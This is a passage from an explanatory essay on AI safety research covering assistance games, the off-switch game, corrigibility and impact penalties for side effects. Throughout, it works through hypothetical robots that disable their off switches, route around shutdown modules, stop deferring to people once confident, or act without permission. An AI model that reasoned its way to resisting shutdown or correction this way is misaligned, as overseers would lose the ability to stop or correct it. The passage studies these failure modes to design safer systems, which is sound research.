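The designers may also leave out the vase. If the robot describes the world only by the box's position and the time, a room with a whole vase and a room with a broken one are the same state. None of the reward functions it considers can distinguish them, so uncertainty doesn't protect the vase, whatever probabilities the robot assigns. Russell argues that designers can't list everything people value, and the same argument applies to listing the features the robot should be uncertain about. This is probably the most serious weakness in the case for uncertainty. Still, listing what might matter is easier than saying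 how much each thing matters, and a broad feature such as the condition of every object in the room covers a great deal.

Most recent work on assistance games starts from a list of possible preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a model in which the person's possible preferences form a finite set. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual assumption that the person and the robot both know the prior. Earlier work mostly considered a few reward functions. *AssistanceZero* has a huge number of possible goals, but they are all houses to build in the video game Minecraft.

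*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the prior, states and actions limit what an assistance game can be uncertain about, and that each raises the old problems again. It also argues that a reward function inferred from today's environment may not apply once the machine has changed that environment. Its deepest objection, drawn from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that if people's values are incommensurable, there is no true utility function to estimate. That matters more for a machine that runs somebody's life than for one that might break a vase, because an owner who has no common measure for friendship and money may still mind very much about the vase.

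Expressing goals in ordinary language is one way to avoid relying on a fixed list of features. In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the set of possible goals grow during a conversation. Their method extracts goals from what the person says, then uses a language model to simulate users with different intentions and estimate how likely each goal is. In tests with synthetic users, it did better than a baseline that didn't track goals explicitly, both in a grocery-shopping task and in a simulated household. "Don't break the vase" can be a goal in this system without a vase feature, but somebody still has to mention the vase or the language model has to generate a goal that includes it.

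A less extreme case is a feature the robot can represent but a person failed to teach. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may always keep it well away from the laptop but forget about how close it comes to people. The coffee's distance from the laptop then hardly varies between demonstrations, while its distance from people varies widely. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this difference to detect what the demonstrations left unclear. The robot explains what it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that would clarify it. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the person's reward better than asking random questions.

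Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, then replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. Before asking anything, the robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about poorly taught ones, and sets the weight of irrelevant features close to zero. In simulation, this did 13 per cent better than the standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups. In one of their demonstrations, a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it, and the robot's list of features includes the cat, a mug and some Lego.

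A language model decides which features are irrelevant. If it included the cat among them, the robot would start out almost certain that the cat didn't matter, which would bring back the problem of the omitted variable. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the diagnosis carry over into the robot's beliefs, and that their method takes its feature list as given. According to *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book, Russell proposes that the machine should be able to add missing features as it goes along, but he doesn't explain how.

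### Misreading people

Both Shah's algorithm and inverse reward design depend on a model of how people act, which can be wrong. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the algorithm had to assume how long Alice had been acting before the robot arrived. It learned little when the assumed time was too short. When the assumed time was too long, it still inferred correctly what the robot shouldn't do, but it got worse at learning that Alice wanted apples, because under that assumption she had picked only two in 100 steps and so couldn't care about them much. These failures were fairly mild, since the errors mostly made the robot fall back on its stated reward.

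Other mistakes may be more harmful. If the gate in the delivery robot's courtyard has been stuck for years because nobody knows how to free it, a robot that assumes people could have freed it at any time will conclude that they like it stuck. The same error could lead it to preserve a leaking pipe. Inferring preferences from the state of a room works best for things people could easily have changed, and vases are unusually easy to remove.

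Answers to direct questions can mislead too. If the owner's answer about the vase is right 80 per cent of the time and the robot allows for that, asking is worth 3 instead of 5. At 60 per cent it is worth 1, no more than breaking the vase without asking. The outcome is worse if the robot trusts the answers too much. If they are right only half the time and the robot believes them completely, asking is worth nothing on average, though the robot expects to gain 5.

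How the robot asks also affects what it learns. Merker and colleagues had the robot tell people which features to concentrate on. When one feature was poorly taught, the simulated robot improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One of the 12 people in their user study "wasn't sure how much to prioritize" the feature.

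### The price of asking

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering questions with that of giving demonstrations, using ratings from two groups of 12 people. Physical demand was much lower for questions, at 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and almost disappeared when physical demand was excluded. So answering questions is less physical work but may take about as much thought. Each person answered ten questions per task, while a robot in a real house could have questions about thousands of things.

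The robot doesn't have to ask every question. In the example of the owner who gets rid of things he dislikes, suppose that asking lowers the robot's score by 0.5 points. The robot should still ask about a vase that has survived for twenty days, because there is an 11 per cent chance that the owner would like it gone. From the thirtieth day on, the vase's survival has made that chance too small to justify a question, and the robot goes around it without asking.

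The machine stops asking because it is confident, but it may be wrong. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* describes a similar worry, called fully updated deference, about machines that stop accepting correction once they have learned all they can from people. The off-switch game raises the same issue for shutting a machine down. The reviewer also thinks an approach based on uncertainty is demanding, because a series of components must each be right enough.

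*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler rule for when to ask. The agent acts on its own when its state is close to one where it has asked before, and otherwise asks a mentor what he would do. It never sees a reward, and its goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would.

This agent has no probability distribution over anyone's preferences. Its caution comes from comparing states, and it learns what people mind from the mentor's advice. If this approach works outside the model, it counts against the uncertainty claim, at least where a competent mentor is available. But the measure of closeness has to include whatever matters. If it ignores vases, a room is equally familiar with or without a vase, and the agent goes straight through.

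## The coffee errand and the off switch

Asking people questions protects them only if the machine accepts their answers, and one possible answer is to switch it off. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent that because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the line to an article Russell wrote for Scientific American in 2016. Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running.

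Suppose a robot scores 100 points for a cup of coffee, minus one point for every second of delay, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 95. If it first spends two seconds disabling its off switch, nobody can switch it off and it scores 98, so it disables the switch. The objective mentions only coffee and time, so the working off switch is an omitted variable, and the robot gains by damaging it. The robot needs no survival instinct to do this, and Russell writes that death is "not bad per se" for a coffee robot.

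The incentive to disable the switch grows with the chance that somebody will want to stop the robot. If the chance of a shutdown were only 1 per cent, leaving the switch alone would be worth 99 points and the robot wouldn't disable it. If its route to the kitchen ran through a room full of vases, and people would try to switch it off half the time, disabling the switch would gain it 48 points. So an objective that leaves out things people care about also gives the machine more reason to resist people when they object.

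Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That plan fails if the machine anticipates those moments. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a machine that simply maximises expected reward is not corrigible if it gets no reward once it is off, gets some reward even in states that people regard as catastrophic, and can tamper with its own rewards. This holds even if the machine is uncertain about the state of the world.

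### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a one-round assistance game. Call the person's gain from the robot's planned action U, measured against the robot doing nothing. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can tell the person its plan and wait. If she lets it go ahead the payoff is U, and if she switches it off the payoff is 0.

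A rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every loss replaced by 0. Without waiting, the robot can get the better of acting and stopping, which is max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, because replacing losses with zeros can't lower an average or make it negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

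Suppose someone asks a robot for coffee, but the kitchen has run out and the robot could take some from a colleague's private supply. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person would be glad (U = +40) and a 40 per cent chance that she would be mortified (U = −60). Acting is worth 24 − 24 = 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24, so the robot leaves its off switch alone and tells her the plan.

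U covers everything the person cares about in the action, so the robot doesn't need a feature for colleagues' coffee. It only has to allow that its plan might be bad for some reason. This is an advantage over inverse reward design and similar methods, which can represent uncertainty only about features that somebody has listed.

The result also depends on her decision tracking U. If a faulty switch cut the power at random half the time, waiting would be worth half E[U], which is never better than the better of acting and stopping. The robot would therefore guard against random shutdowns, such as those caused by lightning, but not against the person switching it off.

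An assistant that is more confident about what a person wants has less incentive to ask first, but it still has some. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from *Human Compatible* about an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. If U, the value of the booking to the guest, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, the expected value is 10 for booking and 18 for asking first. Neth then changes the range to −10 to 90, which makes the assistant 90 per cent sure the guest will like the hotel. The expected value is now 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking. Asking is still better, but if it reduced the value by one point, the assistant would book without asking.

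### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the person in the coffee example misjudges one time in five, in either direction. At 60 per cent confidence, waiting is now worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = 14.4 and acting is worth 0, so the robot still waits. At 95 per cent, waiting is worth 29.8 and acting is worth 35, so the robot takes the coffee without asking.

| Robot's chance that U is +40 | Act at once | Wait for someone who never misjudges | Wait for someone who misjudges one time in five | Best option with the fallible person |
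|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −40 | 8 | −3.2 | Switch itself off |
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 14.4 | Wait |
| 95% | 35 | 38 | 29.8 | Act |

With this fallible person, the robot waits only if its confidence is between about 27 and 86 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent sure would wait only for someone who misjudges less than about 7 per cent of the time.

The robot may also become more confident as it learns. If it starts out 60 per cent sure of a plan and this person approves it twice, with her errors independent each time, the robot becomes 96 per cent sure and stops waiting for her approval. This example puts numbers on the worry that machines will outgrow correction. The person gains from the robot's independence if its estimates are sound, but otherwise she has lost the chance to switch it off before it makes a mistake.

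A fixed error rate is rather harsh on people, who usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who errs mainly when little depends on the choice. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours deferring, more strongly when her decisions follow U closely. If the robot has a firm opinion of the plan, good or bad, that counts against deferring in proportion to how often she would overrule the robot.

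Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every machine as uncertain as possible about what people want. In the simulations, people gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered its value to people, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which revisits the model, describes the requirement as "a fine balance".

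### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a case where they may be wrong. A hidden preference, θ, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky path is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so she gains 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if it is 1. A safer path is always worth 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer has mistakenly typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the risky path appears to be worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if it is 1.

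The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the person orders, because no belief about θ would make the safe path look better. It ignores a shutdown order for the same reason. It is still uncertain about her preferences, but the only two values it considers possible both favour going ahead. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so people are better off without the robot.

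Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person orders the safe path and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can get around the place where the shutdown order takes effect, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, so nobody benefits. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works if the detour leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if the detour leaves it slightly better off, for example because it can put the shutdown button's parts to another use.

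Defenders of the game could reply in two ways. They could have the robot consider more possibilities, including that its own reward formula is wrong. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable, so designers would need approximations with no serious bugs. The robot could also obey orders for a trial period and check that its model predicts them, as Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial and then performs the bad action forever.

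A sign error would ruin most designs, and would turn a penalty for changing the world into a reward for destruction. But Carey's objection is serious because an off switch is meant to work after everything else has failed. He wants a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thinks a value-learning framework could probably describe such a machine, so he objects only to making uncertainty about preferences the sole safeguard.

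### Listening without deferring

Neth's objection to the off-switch game applies even without programming errors. In the hotel example where asking is worth only half a point more than booking, he supposes that the guest's answer is occasionally misleading, perhaps because she is lying, deceiving herself, or speaking over a bad line. An error rate above about 1.2 per cent makes the assistant book without asking.

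At an error rate of 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If the assistant could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would book regardless of the answer. The theorem about free information still holds, but it only gives the assistant a reason to listen to the guest, not to obey. This distinction made no difference in the original game, because a person who never errs always gives an answer worth obeying.

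Some machines may not even have a reason to listen to humans. The theorem assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally avoid evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally hard in general, so a realistic machine should allow for its own mistakes, and in some situations it would then do better to refuse free information. The first problem is awkward for Russell's approach, since the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoids lava only because its designers had it plan for the worst. Such caution may keep a machine away from unfamiliar things while removing the guarantee that it will have a reason to learn about them.

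One reply is that a machine shouldn't defer to someone who is probably wrong, as the toddler example shows. Neth accepts this if the machine has sensible prior beliefs. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. This probably overstates the difficulty, because a prior can be wrong and still leave the machine uncertain enough to defer. The assistant that thought the hotel was worth anything from −40 to 60 would keep asking as long as the guest's answers were wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time.

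Neth, however, disputes that a machine is guaranteed to defer to people. He allows that it might defer most of the time, but one failure could be irreversible. In an example he borrows from *Human Compatible*, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that is confident in the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers might carry it out without asking. He also sees a dilemma for anyone who wants proofs. Interesting theorems require strong assumptions that real machines may not meet, and weaker assumptions that apply widely prove little.

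### When the person knows less than the machine

Deference can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a person wants some files deleted. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

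| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code, because the old code does little harm on the wrong system. So the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without her permission, even though it is uncertain and she is perfectly rational.

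Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a related limit of their own model, in which the robot gets information only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

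### Safeguards in the objective

Some researchers think the coffee problem has a much simpler solution. In 2019 Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. The Facebook argument that followed is recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so its best plan includes pressing it, however small the chance of a shutdown.

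LeCun replied that the robot would stop trying to survive once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that nobody competent would build a very powerful machine without "safeguard terms in the objective" and a way to add more when problems appeared. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they retaliate. Russell answered that he had called it the best plan only in the problem he had defined.

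A safeguard term is weaker than a hard constraint, which rules an action out whatever the robot would gain from it. If the coffee robot loses 10 points for disabling its off switch, the penalty deters it when disabling the switch would gain it 3 points, but not when it would gain 48. A hard constraint would cover both cases, but the robot could still leave the switch alone and lock the kitchen door to keep people away from it. Russell compares such restrictions to tax law because of loopholes like this.

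Russell replied to LeCun that people put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had stopped because "it was the wrong objective function". LeCun found this unremarkable. He said nobody can foresee every effect of an incentive, so people must be able to update objectives, as they update laws.

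They agreed that designers will make mistakes but disagreed about whether people will be able to correct them. LeCun's plan depends on the machine accepting the update. A machine that maximises a fixed objective has the same reason to resist a new objective as a shutdown, because either would lower its score on its current objective. LeCun answered that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, which is true as long as the machine can't stop them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

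### What the errand shows about side effects

The coffee robot's reason to resist shutdown is often weak. When the chance of interruption was 1 per cent, even two seconds spent on the switch was too long to be worthwhile. A robot whose goal is one cup of coffee can never gain more than that cup is worth, so a modest penalty or a small risk of being caught may outweigh the benefit of resisting. A machine with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has far more to lose from being switched off.

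Minor errands aren't a complete answer, though. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when they lose something by doing so. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two proposed remedies besides uncertainty about preferences. Designers can adjust the rewards so that the machine is indifferent to being switched off, or build a machine that plans as if a shutdown will never happen. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley for an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

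The strongest support for the uncertainty claim is *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which proves that a robot facing an imperfectly rational person will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof applies to a robot whose whole aim is to satisfy that person, not to a delivery robot with a narrow task and a penalty for touching the switch. The coffee example is therefore better evidence against fixed objectives without safeguards than for the claim that only uncertainty can make a machine safe.

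An off switch also does little to prevent side effects unless somebody uses it in time. A robot that never disables its off switch could still break a vase when nobody is there to press the switch. In the off-switch game, the robot announces its plan first, but a person who hears "I am going to fetch the coffee" may approve the plan without knowing there is a vase on the route.

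## Avoiding side effects without a model of preferences

A robot that is alone with a vase needs a reason not to break it that doesn't depend on anybody pressing a switch or answering a question. Several designs provide one by limiting how much the machine changes its surroundings or how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. None of these designs gives the machine beliefs about what people want. If one of them works for very capable machines, the uncertainty claim is false.

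### Freezing what the objective omits

The simplest rule is to let the robot change only the attributes its objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Proposition 2 that this rule removes the danger in their model. The designers write a proxy that scores the included attributes exactly as people would if every other attribute stayed at its starting value. As long as the robot keeps the other attributes there, its score equals the value to people, so raising the score raises that value by the same amount. The proof is a single substitution and doesn't depend on compactness, diminishing returns or floors.

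In the recommender example that starts at a value of 16, diversity and well-being are at 7 each. If they have to stay there, their squares use up 98 of the 100 that the limit allows. The best way to divide the remaining 2 between revenue and engagement is to set each to 1, which is where they already are. Freezing diversity and well-being is therefore safe, since the value stays at 16 instead of falling to 14.1, but in this case it brings no improvement.

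Freezing does better when the system starts with room to spare:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being at the start | Value at the start | Value after optimising freely | Value with diversity and well-being frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 12 | 14.1 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 8 | 14.1 | 18.8 |

The designers must still weigh the mentioned attributes correctly. If the proxy counts revenue double, a frozen system that starts at a value of 16 moves to a revenue of 1.26 and an engagement of 0.63, and its value falls to 15.9. The loss is small because the robot could do little.

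People can get more value from a robot that holds some attributes constant by changing which ones it holds constant. In Proposition 5, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have the human put two attributes into the proxy at each step: the one whose increase would currently help people most for the share of the limit it uses, and the one whose increase would help least. The robot holds everything else constant. The value starts at 16, and the human first names revenue and diversity. The robot moves both to 5, which raises the value to 18. The human then names engagement and well-being, and the robot moves those to 5 as well, which raises the value to 20, the highest the limit allows. The robot never learns what anybody values, but at each step a person has to know what people are short of and tell the robot.

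The hard part is getting a robot to hold everything else constant, because the designers can't list everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Researchers working on impact penalties have tried to avoid this problem by penalising change in the world as a whole.

### A penalty for making a difference

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider goals that are harmless in a weak machine and dangerous in a powerful one. A powerful AI could filter somebody's spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a woman's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. They propose giving the AI the objective

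U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't earn enough from the task to make up for an enormous impact.

They measure impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The designers send the AI's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has a low impact if the likely futures given X are much like those given ¬X.

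In a strict physical sense no action has a low impact, since moving one atom eventually changes the positions of countless others. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of variables and ignore all differences that don't show up in them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any such set:

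R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

Suppose the only variable is whether the flower bed in the courtyard is intact, and the bed has a 98 per cent chance of staying intact without the delivery robot. If the robot's plan lowers that to 40 per cent, R is 0.58. If the robot takes the corridor, R is 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables includes the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, which hardly anyone cares about. The list is meant to cover so many varied quantities, millions or billions of them, that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some. In Russell's approach, by contrast, the machine must learn which variables matter. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

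Comparing probabilities also avoids blaming the AI for accidents. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins the election by one vote. Nobody could have predicted this, so it doesn't count as a large impact.

The formula can miss large changes, though, because with billions of variables, every complete set of values is extremely unlikely. Suppose a million sets are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. The AI has changed everything, yet R is only one in a million, because no single set has become much more or less likely. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest gives 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula might work.

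They also suggest measuring impact by how easy it is to detect. If no trace remains of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, they would measure how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to decide, at odds of ten to one, whether the AI had ever been on. If the AI had taken over the world, the evidence would be everywhere and the observer would need very little data.

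### Setting the weight

The designers still have to choose μ. Suppose an AI can do nothing, filter one account's spam for 60 points with an impact of 2, or shut down the internet for 100 points with an impact of 50. If μ is 10, filtering scores 60 − 10 × 2 = 40, doing nothing scores 0 and shutting down the internet scores −400. The AI filters the spam at any μ between about 0.83 and 30, so the designers could start with a very large value and lower it until the AI did something useful.

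Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be much narrower or may not exist. The news that an AI had done anything might affect economic policy or the development of other AIs. If this raised the impact of filtering spam from 2 to 40 while the impact of shutting down the internet stayed at 50, the AI would do nothing at a μ above 2 and shut down the internet at a μ below 2. No value of μ would make it only filter the spam, so designers who lowered μ gradually would go directly from an AI that does nothing to one that shuts down the internet.

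A low-impact AI also can't help with a problem that calls for a large impact, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, Alice and Bob, which each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser. The designers make Alice's objective depend only on cases in which Bob was never switched on. In those cases the laser misses even if Alice gives the correct coordinate, so giving it has almost no impact, and she does. Bob's objective works the same way, so people get both coordinates and can hit the asteroid. The method fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and see each other working.

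Several low-impact AIs could also have a large, unwanted impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein can fix this case by making each AI indifferent to the others, but they point out that a design may be unsafe even when no one can find further objections to it. Their proposal is theoretical. In a later review, *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

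### Which world to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into two choices. At each step, their agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty.

The two simple rules for the vase correspond to two baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was before the robot acted, and it fails in the case of the customer's sushi. The *inaction baseline*, close to Armstrong and Levinstein's, is the world as it would have been without the robot. The vase would have broken in that world, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole, and it puts the rescued vase back on the belt.

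A group led by Alexander Turner introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which avoids both problems. It compares the present state with the one the robot would be in if it had done nothing for just the last step. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, as it collects the reward. From the next step on, the vase would be intact on the floor even if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. The robot isn't penalized when the sushi reaches the customer, since that would have happened if it had stood still.

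Comparing single steps would miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, the vase is still whole when the penalty for that action is calculated. When the vase does break, it also breaks in the baseline, so the robot receives no penalty. To correct this, the designers simulate both versions of the world some way into the future, with the robot doing nothing in either, and compare the results. The vase breaks only in the simulation that starts with it on the belt, so the robot is penalized when it puts the vase there.

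Doing nothing isn't always harmless, however. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Because its side effects are compared with those of a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Wainwright and Eckersley (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019) add that the driver might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

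The stepwise baseline also fails when the wind may knock over a vase if the robot leaves the front door open. The robot is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the open door and the expected breakage, so the robot gains nothing by preventing it. If the penalty covers improvements as well as losses, the robot is even penalized for closing the door.

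### Counting the futures that remain open

The other choice is the measure of distance, d. One option is to penalize the robot when it can no longer return to the baseline state. This works for a single vase but fails for the box in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which the robot can push into a corner or to the side. The robot can push the box back from the side, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Since it can't return to the exact starting state after either move, both bring the maximum penalty, so the robot takes the shorter route and jams the box in the corner.

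Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, *relative reachability*, counts how many states the robot has put out of reach. Reachability, written R(x; y), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more quickly the robot can get from state x to state y. In the version without discounting, it is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

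d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible arrangements. If all three are whole, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can no longer reach the four in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Jamming the box likewise brings a larger penalty than pushing it aside, because every state with the box elsewhere in the room becomes unreachable.

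In this example, each further broken vase adds less to the measure. The second removes two more arrangements and adds 0.25, and the third adds 0.125. Suppose β is 10 and the detour round each vase takes 3 points' worth of time. The robot goes round the first vase, because breaking it would lose 5 points. But if it breaks one by accident, breaking the next would lose only 2.5 points, so the robot drives through that one on purpose. The measure treats a hundred broken vases as worse than one, but at most twice as bad.

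Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures on small grid worlds. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the agents on a scale from 0, for the unsafe behaviour, to 1, for the behaviour they wanted. These are the results for relative reachability, in a version that discounts slower routes:

| Test | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
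|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the way to a customer | 0.8 | 0 | Good | Good |
| Vase to take off the belt | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Box that can get stuck | 0 | Good | Good | Good |

An agent with no penalty did well in both belt tests, so the zeros in those rows reflect harm that the penalty caused. A poor choice of baseline can therefore be worse than having no protection against side effects. Without discounting, however, relative reachability passes the vase test even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent incurs no penalty for it and has nothing to undo.

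The researchers also tuned β separately for each test, choosing the value that did best on a score the agent couldn't see. Designers of a real robot would have no such score. The results therefore show that a suitable penalty exists for these rooms, but not that designers would find it.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth keeping reachable, and computing it requires comparing every state with every other. That is a million comparisons for a room with a thousand states, and a real house has far more states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the states with a short list of other goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue those goals if it switched to them.

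The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent could expect under that function if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Since the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, the method divides the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). The agent then maximises

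R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for its task and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing the robot could score 8, 5 and 7 on them, for a total of 20. If it breaks the vase, it could score 8, 2 and 3. The changes add up to 7, so with a λ of 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23 points. If it goes round the vase, it could score 7.9, 5 and 6.8, and it loses only about 0.01. On a task worth 1 point, the robot breaks the vase only if the short cut is worth more than about 0.22 points.

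The auxiliary goals can be random. For each one, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, using no information about the designers' wishes. They usually used thirty such goals, but found that five were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals depend on the same things. Spilt paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that involves making anything. Such damage probably also interferes with whatever the designers want.

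The penalty counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to achieve goals, which discourages it from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be switched off can't achieve any goal, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability to pursue all of them, and a penalty for decreases alone would allow that.

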